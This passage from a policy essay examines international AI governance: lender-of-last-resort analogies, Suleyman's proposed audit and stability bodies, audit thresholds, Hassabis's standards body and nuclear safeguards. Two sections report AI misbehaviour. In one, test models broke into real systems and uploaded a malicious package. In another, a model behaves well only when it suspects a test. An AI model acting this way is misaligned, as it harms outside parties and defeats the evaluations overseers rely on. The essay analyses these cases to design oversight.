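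Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks these rules need updating. He writes that our circumstances "differ hugely" from Bagehot's (Tucker 2024). His main revision is to make soundness an absolute condition. In *Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks*, Tucker (2020) argues that a central bank should never lend to a firm it knows to be "fundamentally bust", because the loan would help some creditors at the expense of others.

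Suppose the bank's loans will eventually bring in only 60. The bank owes 60 to depositors who can leave at once and 40 to long-term lenders. If the authorities close the bank and collect the loans patiently, everyone gets 80% of what they are owed. If a central bank instead lends 40 against the loans, the depositors leave with all their money. The central bank then takes back its 40 from the 60 the loans bring in, and the long-term lenders share the remaining 20, half of what they are owed. Tucker thinks only an elected government should make a choice like that.

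He finds the same principle in the panic of 1866. On 10 May the Bank of England let Overend, Gurney & Co., one of the largest money-market dealers in the world, fail, and then almost immediately offered emergency loans to everyone else. The economist Laurence Ball has objected that Bagehot never directly stated a solvency condition. Tucker accepts that Bagehot's wording is ambiguous, but replies that if Bagehot meant something else, Bagehot was wrong.

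Tucker's other revisions are about authority. He wants legislatures to set the lender's purpose and powers in law, and he wants it clear beforehand what happens when a central bank reaches the limit of those powers in a crisis. He also takes up questions Bagehot did not cover, such as whether to lend to firms that aren't banks and what to do about a shortage of foreign currency.

### Three possible meanings

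A "lender of last resort" for technology could mean a body with final responsibility, one with emergency powers, or one that supplies money or expertise to states that cannot cope.

**Final responsibility** is the meaning that the book's wording best supports. Suleyman and Bhaskar write in their eighth chapter that the nation-state "takes final responsibility for the technologies society produces". They give this role to each state, not to a global institution. They also say that states are already under massive strain. Calling states the last resort therefore describes who is responsible now, but it doesn't give them any new ability to act. A state that is responsible for the technologies its own society produces may also do little about the harm they cause in other countries.

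**Emergency powers** would let an institution stop a dangerous technology quickly. Bremmer and Suleyman want their proposed stability board to be able to order the removal of an extremely dangerous model. The American government showed how a national version might work in June 2026, when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, without any established rules or protocol. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

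The order suggests that a government can act very fast against a company on its own territory. It was also the kind of improvised intervention Tucker's rules are meant to prevent, because nobody had decided in advance what would justify or end a freeze. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and proposed a self-regulatory body for AI, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that the idea was gaining support. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would prefer a government agency that could block unsafe models, as the aviation regulator can ground aircraft.

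Powers like these can also be abused. Leicht's *Locked Down* proposes dividing them between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside parties. This would make abuse harder but could slow the response. One way to limit the delay would be to let a single official order a freeze of a few days but require others to agree to any extension.

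In the meaning closest to banking, the body would lend **money and expertise** to those who had run short of them. Bremmer and Suleyman's board would pool expertise as well as give orders. A country whose hospitals had lost their computers to an attack could ask for engineers, replacement equipment and money to pay for both. Providing this help would need much less authority than taking down a model, because the country would have asked for it, but it would do nothing to stop the next attack.

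### What carries over from central banking

A central bank's greatest advantage is that it can create the money it lends. In *The Repertoire of Official Sector Interventions in the Financial System*, Tucker (2009) traces everything about central banking to this ability to issue the economy's base money. The bank doesn't run out of money to lend as long as people trust that the money will keep its value.

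A technology body would quickly run out of engineers. If it had 300 and each stricken country needed 50, it could help only six countries at once. If governments expected a shortage, they might all ask for engineers before they were sure they needed them, causing a run on the lender itself. Software is an exception because anyone can copy a repair for a security flaw at almost no cost once it is written, so the body could supply repairs nearly as freely as a central bank supplies money. But people still have to install them, and a hospital with old equipment and no computer staff may leave a free repair unused for months.

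A central bank's readiness to lend can also stop a panic, because depositors panic out of fear that others will withdraw their money first. Viruses and malware spread whether or not people believe that help is coming. An emergency body would reduce the damage from either but wouldn't remove the original danger. It could calm secondary panics, such as the hoarding of medicines.

Races between states are more like bank runs, at least when the states are in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, a state got 2 if both raced and 0 if it held back while its rival raced. Suppose an outside guarantor promised to raise that 0 to 2.5. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Both states would hold back, and the guarantor would never have to act on its promise, just as a central bank doesn't have to lend when its promise to do so prevents a run.

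This is the most attractive version of the analogy, but such a guarantee would be very hard to set up. The guarantor would have to promise to compensate a great power for falling behind in AI, perhaps with access to equally good models or with military protection, and the power would have to believe the promise. The guarantee also wouldn't work in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state would still do better by racing even if its rival held back.

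Bagehot's conditions are also hard to apply to technology. A central bank can refuse to lend to an insolvent firm and protect the sound ones around it, as the Bank of England did in 1866. An emergency body for technology could not safely abandon a careless country, because a pathogen that spread there would soon reach its neighbours. The nearest equivalent of collateral might be an agreement by states and companies to let inspectors see their systems before they could receive help.

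Judging who is sound also requires information collected before the crisis. *Regimes for Lender of Last Resort Assistance to Illiquid Monetary Institutions* (Tucker, 2023), a report for the Swiss finance ministry after Credit Suisse failed, treats last-resort lending as one part of a system that also includes banking supervision and ways of dealing with failed banks. A technology body would likewise need auditors who already knew which models were dangerous and which countries had weak defences. An essay from the National University of Singapore argues that the world should not wait for a catastrophe before building such institutions, and describes the UN's new AI bodies as only a beginning.

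The timing also differs. A central bank that lends too much in an emergency can ask for the money back, but nobody can recall a published model. An emergency body would therefore have the most power over a model before its release, when it would be least certain that there was an emergency.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk because one expects a rescue. In September 2007 Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, warned that rescuing reckless lenders would penalise careful firms and make future crises worse. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied that refusing to act for fear of moral hazard could be at least as dangerous. They agreed that the borrower's solvency mattered.

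The same problem could affect AI companies. Suppose a developer can spend 20 on extra tests that reduce the chance of a disaster from 5% to 2%, and the disaster would cost 1,000. The tests save 30 on average, so a developer that has to pay for the whole disaster will run them. If an emergency fund would pay half, the tests save the developer only 15, and it will skip them. The tests are worthwhile for the developer only if it has to pay more than two-thirds of the disaster's cost.

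Most developers probably already bear much less than that, because a victim in another country would struggle to prove which model an attacker used, let alone win damages, so an emergency fund wouldn't make them much more careless. It might affect governments more, because they suffer when their own hospitals and power stations fail. A finance minister who expected foreign engineers to arrive after an attack could easily postpone the spending that would have prevented it.

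Central banks deal with moral hazard partly by charging a higher interest rate. A technology fund could recover its costs from the developer or the careless government, but this wouldn't work if the developer had few assets or the government was poor. The fund could also make help conditional on basic precautions, such as installing security updates and screening DNA orders. Tucker's analysis suggests that such a condition would be hard to enforce. If a central bank promises not to rescue bust firms and then rescues them in a crisis, people stop believing its promises. The fund would be under even more pressure to help, because refusing would punish patients and other bystanders. It would probably do better to pay for the precautions in advance.

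Conditions and penalties could also discourage people from asking for help. Sound banks often avoid borrowing from a central bank because others might take it as a sign of serious trouble. Tucker calls this the stigma problem. An AI company that had lost control of a model would have similar reasons to keep quiet. To get early warnings, a body would need to keep some reports confidential and treat minor ones as routine.

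### Rescuing people and rescuing companies

A lender of last resort for technology would protect people from dangerous technology, which is different from a state guarantee for the companies that make it. The two ideas became confused in 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on Tyler Cowen's podcast that he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort". The day the episode appeared, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she expected a federal "backstop" to help finance the company's data centres.

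Both soon clarified their remarks, as Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* recounts. Friar said the word "backstop" had muddied her point. Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres and had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. He added that he and Cowen had been talking about catastrophes, such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, not rescuing a company. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout.

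As Altman explained it, his remark was close to the idea of final responsibility, because only a government could deal with damage on that scale. Guaranteeing a company's debts would be a different policy, and could make containment harder. A government that stood to lose billions if an AI company failed would have a financial reason to let the company release a model whose safety was in doubt.

### An open-weight model used for attacks

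The Beijing company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 24 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Baptista (2026), in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported that the model has about three trillion parameters and that Moonshot had reduced its offensive abilities amid growing fears that autonomous AI would make hacking much worse. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that the company published an unusually frank account of how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attack code.

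Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The weights became public on 4 November, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing skills back in.

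Moonshot took more care than it had to. In a hypothetical case, criminals adapt an open-weight model from one country and use it to shut down hospitals in several others. Somebody would have to warn the other countries, assess the model, restrict its use and repair the damage.

| Task | Who could do it | Where the duty is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The developer, security companies and the first victims' cyber agencies | No general duty to alert every country at risk |
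| Assess | AI safety institutes and independent researchers | No institute has to test the model on other countries' behalf |
| Restrict | The developer's government, websites that host the weights and cloud companies | No body can order all of them to act together |
| Repair | Software makers, hospitals and national cyber agencies | Nobody has to help a country that can't pay |

Open weights make assessment easier because any institute with enough computing power can download the model and test it without the company's permission. Several might do so within days, but they could reach different conclusions, and governments would have no agreed way to decide between them.

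Restriction would be much harder. The developer could stop offering the model through its own website, and the main hosting sites could delete their copies. Cloud companies could refuse to run it, which would matter because few criminals own enough hardware for a model this large. None of this would affect copies on private machines. The developer's government might also object to a takedown. Fortune reported in July that President Xi had signalled continued support for open-source AI, so Beijing would probably want strong evidence before acting against a leading Chinese model.

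International law offers the victims only a little help. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. Lawyers disagree about how this rule applies to cyberattacks, and it would be a considerable stretch to apply it to a company that lawfully published a model that foreigners later misused.

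An emergency body could therefore contribute most before a model's weights are published and after an attack. Moonshot announced its model eleven days before the deadline for publishing the weights. Outside testers with early access could have used that time to check its results, and could have asked for a delay if they found something worse. After an attack, the body could pay for repairs in countries that couldn't afford them. Leicht notes that the worst risks have so far appeared in closed models, because only a few companies have had systems capable enough to pose them. That leaves some time to set up both arrangements before open models catch up.

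### Models that entered outside systems during tests

Even a closed model can cause trouble abroad before its developer releases it. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

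These companies could easily restrict their models by stopping the tests. Warning the people affected was harder. All three companies acknowledged the incidents publicly, but it is unconfirmed whether they told the owners of the systems first, or which governments they told. The order matters because an owner may need to shut out an intruder within hours. Anyone who downloads a malicious package needs to know just as quickly, and may live in a country whose government has no contact with the company.

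Existing reporting duties may not cover such cases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but its definition of a serious incident focuses on outcomes such as deaths, major damage and the disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that did no lasting harm might not qualify, even though other developers could learn from it that their own tests might go wrong in the same way. A useful international rule would require developers to tell the owner of the breached system immediately, the cyber agency in the owner's country within a day, and other developers as soon as the owner was safe.

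## The audit authority and the stability board

Rules for reporting incidents need an organisation to collect and check the reports. In the late summer of 2023, Suleyman proposed two international bodies that could do this. The AI Audit Authority, from his book with Bhaskar, would only gather facts. The Geotechnology Stability Board, from his article with Bremmer, would also act in a crisis, and could order a dangerous model to be removed from the internet.

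### The AI Audit Authority

Suleyman and Bhaskar admit that audits sound dull but call them "critical to containment", because people can trust a safety measure only if someone can verify that it works. They would start with unintrusive work, such as tracking important training data sets, published research and publicly known incidents. They also want companies that sell access to AI models to check who their customers are, as banks do.

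Under the book's plan, the authority would do the international part of this work by establishing how large the leading models are and when one crosses a capability threshold. Its auditors would ask, for example, whether a system can improve itself, set its own goals or acquire resources without human oversight, and whether its developer trained it to deceive.

The audit authority would leave others to make the rules. Suleyman and Bhaskar want governments to let only certified developers produce the most sophisticated AI systems, DNA synthesizers and quantum computers, and to attach binding safety standards to each licence. A government could use an audit as grounds for refusing a licence, and diplomats could use one to challenge a rival that had broken an agreement.

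The main reason to start with an auditor is that governments would give up less to it than to a regulator. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of monitoring. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In the middle of the range, an outside body checks whether each state has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them. In the most intrusive form, inspectors visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

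Even a mediocre auditor could help two rivals in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, a state did better by restraining itself only if it saw more than a two-in-three chance that its rival would do the same. Suppose the state puts that chance at 50%, and the authority gives a clean report to 95% of states that are keeping their promises and, by mistake, to 30% of those that are cheating. After a clean report, the chance that the rival is showing restraint rises to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.15), or 76%, which is above the two-thirds threshold. The authority would have changed the outcome without any power to punish. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same report would not change the outcome unless someone else penalised cheats.

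### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman take their model from finance. Ordinary bank supervision looks after one bank at a time, while "macroprudential" policy looks after the stability of the whole financial system. They call their equivalent for AI "technoprudentialism". Its aim is to identify and reduce risks to global stability without choking off innovation, and it has five principles:

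1. Precautionary: developers and owners should have to show that a system is reasonably safe, because some harms may be irreversible.
2. Agile: the rules should change as quickly as the technology does.
3. Inclusive: technology companies should attend summits and sign agreements alongside states, and scientists, trade unions and civil society should have seats too.
4. Impermeable: the rules should cover every country and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to users. Joining should be easy and leaving should be costly.
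5. Targeted: regulators should fit the tool to the risk, with voluntary guidance for some uses and strict enforcement for others.

These are hard to satisfy together. Ho and colleagues note that setting international standards tends to be slow, and that a broad membership makes it slower. They suggest that small groups of states at the frontier may have to deal with urgent risks first. This is faster but leaves some countries out, at least for a while. It seems worthwhile, since the earlier calculation with ten countries showed that careful states can greatly reduce the risk even if one stays careless.

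The inclusive principle is the most controversial. In the IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), Bremmer and Suleyman concede that bringing companies into high diplomacy "may veer toward unprecedented", but they think any scheme that leaves them out will fail. The obvious danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Bremmer and Suleyman tell governments to guard against this, mainly by keeping a final veto.

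A veto lets governments block a bad rule that companies want, but it doesn't help when companies persuade governments to drop a good one, which is probably the more common form of regulatory capture. Companies have to supply information and follow the rules, but governments can require both by law without giving them seats. Suleyman was running an AI company when he recommended the seats.

### A scientific panel and controls on hardware

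Bremmer and Suleyman want at least three separate regimes. One is a global scientific body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments then go through the summary line by line with its scientists, who can reject any change that conflicts with the underlying report. This makes it difficult for a government to dismiss the findings later.

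It also depends on a large scientific literature and plenty of time. Ho and colleagues report that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. The panel's last two full syntheses came out nine years apart, in 2014 and 2023, and AI reports that infrequent would be useless.

AI risk also lacks an established science that could protect the experts from political pressure. Ho and colleagues conclude that a panel with broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, and that smaller, less formal advisory groups may respond faster. The United Nations has since created an AI panel.

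Another regime would slow the arms race between the United States and China. Bremmer and Suleyman would apply monitoring methods from arms control to advanced chips and data centres, with limits "proposed and policed by a third party". They don't name a third party that both governments would accept. They also admit that controls on hardware do little once a developer has trained a model, because running it takes far fewer chips.

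Within weeks Suleyman was recommending a quite different approach, in which the United States would use its control of the chips to make others accept AI rules (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption*). A neutral inspector might reassure Beijing, but American control over the supply gives China a reason to make its own chips.

### From the Financial Stability Board to a Geotechnology Stability Board

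The last regime, the Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond when prevention failed. It would pool the expertise of national regulators and standards bodies to stop a crisis in one country from spreading. It would deal directly with the biggest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compare to banks so large that their failure would endanger everyone else. It would also stop companies from avoiding rules by moving their headquarters, and take responsibility for open-source AI.

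Its model is the Financial Stability Board, which the leaders of the G20 group of large economies created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Central bankers, finance ministries and regulators meet there to look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree on what to do about them. They decide by consensus, and the board's charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

The board can still be influential. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage around the world. National regulators then use their own laws to make these banks hold extra capital. This works because the board's members already have legal power over banks, and each suffers if a big foreign bank collapses.

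In an emergency, the members act on their own. When Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the list, was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over. The Financial Stability Board later published a review of the lessons.

| Task | How the Financial Stability Board does it | What the Geotechnology Stability Board would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Find weaknesses | Members share what their regulators know | Access to unreleased models, which many regulators don't have |
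| Agree on rules | Members decide by consensus and pass their own laws | AI regulators in countries that have none |
| Respond to a crisis | Members use their own powers and money | Power to order a removal, or to direct national authorities to make one |
| Deal with a state that refuses | Publicity and pressure from other members | A penalty that a powerful state would notice |

Bremmer and Suleyman therefore ask for much more than their model provides. They call the board "technocratic", which suits the first two tasks in the table. But a board that can overrule a government on what its citizens may publish is political, and states would have to give it that authority by treaty.

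### Ordering a model's removal

Bremmer and Suleyman accept that giving the board power to take down a dangerous model means "some level of online censorship". The board could take down a model that was published lawfully in one country because officials from other countries objected to it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it is unclear how far this protection extends to model weights. Some governments would also be tempted to call a model dangerous because it answers questions about their own history.

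A narrow power would be easier to defend. The board could order a model's removal only after independent testers had shown that it gave serious help with one of a few listed harms, such as making a pathogen. The board could publish its reasons and let the order lapse after a month unless a panel of judges renewed it.

The more harm a removal would prevent, the less sure the board needs to be that the model is dangerous. Suppose that wrongly removing a useful model for a month does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a dangerous one online does 100. If removal prevents all the harm from a dangerous model, it is worth ordering when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. If copies have already spread and removal prevents only a tenth of the harm, the chance has to be above about 9%. The board would need to act within hours to prevent much of the harm, which leaves little time for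 the testing that would make its order legitimate. Testing models before release would avoid most of this problem.

### The designs by function

Ho and colleagues, who include researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, list eight jobs that international AI institutions might do and group them into four institutional models.

| Model | Main functions | Part of Suleyman's designs that fits |
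|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | The scientific panel, and some of the Audit Authority's fact-finding |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, monitor compliance, perhaps control inputs such as chips | The Audit Authority for monitoring, the hardware regime for monitoring and inputs, the stability board for standards |
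| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI and give more countries access to it | None |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on safety | None, though the book separately proposes an Apollo programme for safety |

Crisis response, the stability board's main job, is not among the eight functions. The nearest match is controlling inputs, which Ho and colleagues define broadly enough to include managing models.

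The two empty rows matter because states need a reason to join. Bremmer and Suleyman want states to benefit from joining and lose out by leaving, but they say little about how to arrange this. Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation could limit access to advanced AI or computing power to its members, and that members could refuse to import AI from countries without its certificate. A collaborative that supplied good models would make the offer of access credible.

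Sharing powerful models carries risks because the same general-purpose system may help both a hospital and a weapons programme. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do much for countries that lack the schools, infrastructure and businesses to use it.

### Deciding which models to audit

No authority could examine every model, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to audit. Training compute was the obvious criterion in 2023 because it is a single number that developers know before training begins, and Suleyman wanted audits of scale. The American executive order of that year, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

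That threshold would now miss much of the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders couldn't have corrected the problem by guessing.

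Better algorithms cause most of the difficulty. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to 10^25 after two years to catch equally capable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year, which would require a drop to roughly 3 × 10^24 over the same period. The EU's AI Act already uses 10^25 as a sign that a model may pose systemic risks, so it could still cover many of the models that Kaplan describes. But lowering the threshold also brings in more developers whose models are far from the frontier.

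Compute remains useful for deciding which companies to watch. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips is worth auditing even if it uses little compute to train any single model.

Measured capability could then determine which of its models need a full audit. On an index of general capability built by Epoch AI, a research group, frontier models improved by an average of about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. An authority could cover every model within 0.6 units of the leader, which would include models up to about a year behind it. The threshold would rise automatically as the leading model improved.

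A moving threshold would eventually let dangerous models escape audits, though, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a more capable model appears. The authority would also need fixed thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities. Some developers already specify these in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological or nuclear weapons.

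To test for this, a developer can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed. The groups have to be large. If 5% succeed without the model and 10% with it, a trial with 50 people in each group couldn't reliably distinguish the doubling from chance.

Capability triggers are also somewhat circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. The authority could run a short automated screening on every new model from the largest developers and reserve the expensive tests for those with high scores. Any such system depends on accurate tests, and the funder Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect.

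### Models that suspect a test

An auditor also wants to know what a model will do when nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass and still be dangerous.

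The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion made this model behave better. If the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, its good behaviour might well continue there. An auditor should worry most about a large difference between testing and ordinary use.

Even many repeated tests can miss a dangerous model. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever it doesn't suspect a test, but recognizes 96% of tests. Each test has a 4% chance of exposing it, so 100 independent tests would expose it about 98% of the time. If it misbehaves only one in twenty times when it doesn't suspect a test, the chance falls to about 18%. Real tests would do worse, because a clue that gives one test away probably gives away others like it.

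An audit authority would find it easier to prove a model dangerous than to certify it as safe. If a model breaks into a secure network during a test, it has the ability to do so, even if it suspected a test. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since the model may have held back or the testers may have used poor prompts. Developers often need this weaker evidence, because they justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities stop short of some dangerous level. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that fewer and fewer tests are hard enough to show this.

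Some of the most useful facts auditors can gather are about the company and don't depend on how a model behaves in a test. Auditors can check how well the company protects its model weights from theft, which employees can use unreleased models, and whether it ran the safety tests it says it ran. They can also read the records of a decision to release a model to see whether managers followed their own policy.

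Auditors could also examine models after release. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on interviews with 25 experts, treats audits before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. An auditor with access to anonymised records of real use could compare a model's behaviour there with its behaviour in tests. A large difference would be a warning even if the model had passed every test.

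### Access and payment

All of this requires the company to give auditors access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading systems before and after deployment and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Private auditors have started similar work. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI and one of Ho's co-authors, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's scale of assurance, in which auditors can offer more confidence when they have more access.

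AVERI worked with Google DeepMind on an audit in 2026, using a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where outsiders can examine sensitive material under agreed restrictions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Carly Tryens calling this a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". The audit suggests that willing companies can open up to auditors without handing over their secrets.

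An auditor who depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the DeepMind work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, for using their models. These credits are a smaller temptation than a fee, but an auditor who needs them could still lose them by criticising the company that provides them. To pay for audits on a larger scale, Brundage suggested a pooled industry fund, in which no company would pay its own auditor.

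A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, already have much of the necessary expertise, but that no system requires independent evaluation. It adds that insurers could cover catastrophic AI risks more easily if they could rely on an independent assessment. They might then charge careless developers more, which would give companies a commercial reason to accept audits.

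An international authority would find it harder to get access to models. American officials would be reluctant to let a Chinese auditor examine an unreleased American model, and Chinese officials would be just as reluctant to admit an American auditor. Ho and colleagues expect states to worry that inspections will reveal secrets to their adversaries.

One solution is for national institutes to test models at home while the authority checks their methods and a sample of their results. Less secret information would cross borders, but the authority would depend on the honesty, competence and stability of each national tester. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that the head of the American testing centre had resigned after about three months, and that the centre was believed to have lost influence in disputes within the administration.

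### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body that would deal with both access and money. It would be modelled on FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under a government agency. AI companies would fund it, but most of its board members would be independent.

Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the American market. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country, and the body would keep updating the benchmarks that define the frontier. According to Axios, it could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if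 the dangers grew. Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of 2026.

The plan combines parts of Suleyman's two designs. Like the Audit Authority, the body would start by examining models. It could eventually keep a dangerous one off the market, which would give it some of the stability board's power without a treaty. Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk were favourable but more guarded. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a similar body, and that Scott Bessent had helped to develop the proposal.

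So much support from the industry is convenient but also a reason for suspicion. FINRA's record shows how an industry can capture its regulator. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". A consultancy that advises securities lawyers found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label, but FINRA didn't apply it to any of them in the first year. The consultancy's clients may benefit from such findings, though it used public information that others can check.

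*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) goes further, arguing that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. Hassabis's independent majority would reduce the danger, provided the companies didn't choose the independent members. A compulsory levy would also be safer than voluntary contributions, because a company couldn't stop paying after a bad result. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards, and a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory. Without a timetable, the voluntary stage could last as long as the companies wanted.

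Control over access to American customers would give the body considerable influence abroad. Many countries' drug regulators already rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration, and AI regulators might treat the new body's approval the same way. But a foreign developer that gives its model away has no American sales to lose, and Americans could download the weights from a website overseas. Kahn points out that a government that built a powerful model for its own armed forces would also have no reason to submit it, because it wouldn't want to sell it in the United States.

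China is also unlikely to accept a body that answers to Washington as a neutral judge of its models. Hassabis's body could still become the American part of an international system. China and other countries would need their own testers, and an authority like the one Suleyman and Bhaskar propose could check all the testers against the same standards. Governments would have to agree separately on how to cover military models.

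## How the proposed bodies differ from arms-control and other international organisations

Suleyman modelled his two bodies mostly on ones in finance and climate science. But his book with Bhaskar also calls for an equivalent of the nuclear treaty, and most organisations that have long inspected dangerous technologies deal with weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees a ban on chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful agreement to phase out a dangerous product, though it doesn't deal with weapons.

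| | IAEA | OPCW | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol | Suleyman's two AI bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of control | Nuclear material that could go into weapons | Chemical weapons and their ingredients | Biological weapons | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and some that warm the climate | Dangerous AI models |
| Holders | Governments and power companies | Governments and chemical companies | Governments, universities, hospitals and companies | Chemical and appliance companies | A few frontier developers, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model |
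| What anyone can count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Tonnes of chemicals, numbers of shells | Very little, because organisms multiply | Tonnes made, imported and exported | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| Inspectors | The agency's own | The organisation's own | None | None, but states report figures and scientists measure the air | Auditors, if states and companies let them in |
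| Consequence of a breach | Report to the UN Security Council | Loss of voting rights, referral to the UN | Complaint to the Security Council | Help first, then possible loss of trading rights | Bad publicity, or an order to remove a model |
| Members | 191 states with safeguards agreements | 193 states | Nearly 190 states | 197 states and the EU | Undecided, but companies would have seats |
| Speed of rule changes | Years for new inspection powers | About two years to add a new nerve agent | No new binding rules since 1975 | Months for a tighter timetable | As fast as the technology, in theory |

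### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA was founded in 1957. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, which are checks on whether a state uses nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA (2025). In 2024, IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations.

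Safeguards are largely a form of bookkeeping. A state tells the agency how much nuclear material each site holds, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors then compare the books with what they find by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and sending samples to a laboratory. The basic calculation is:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

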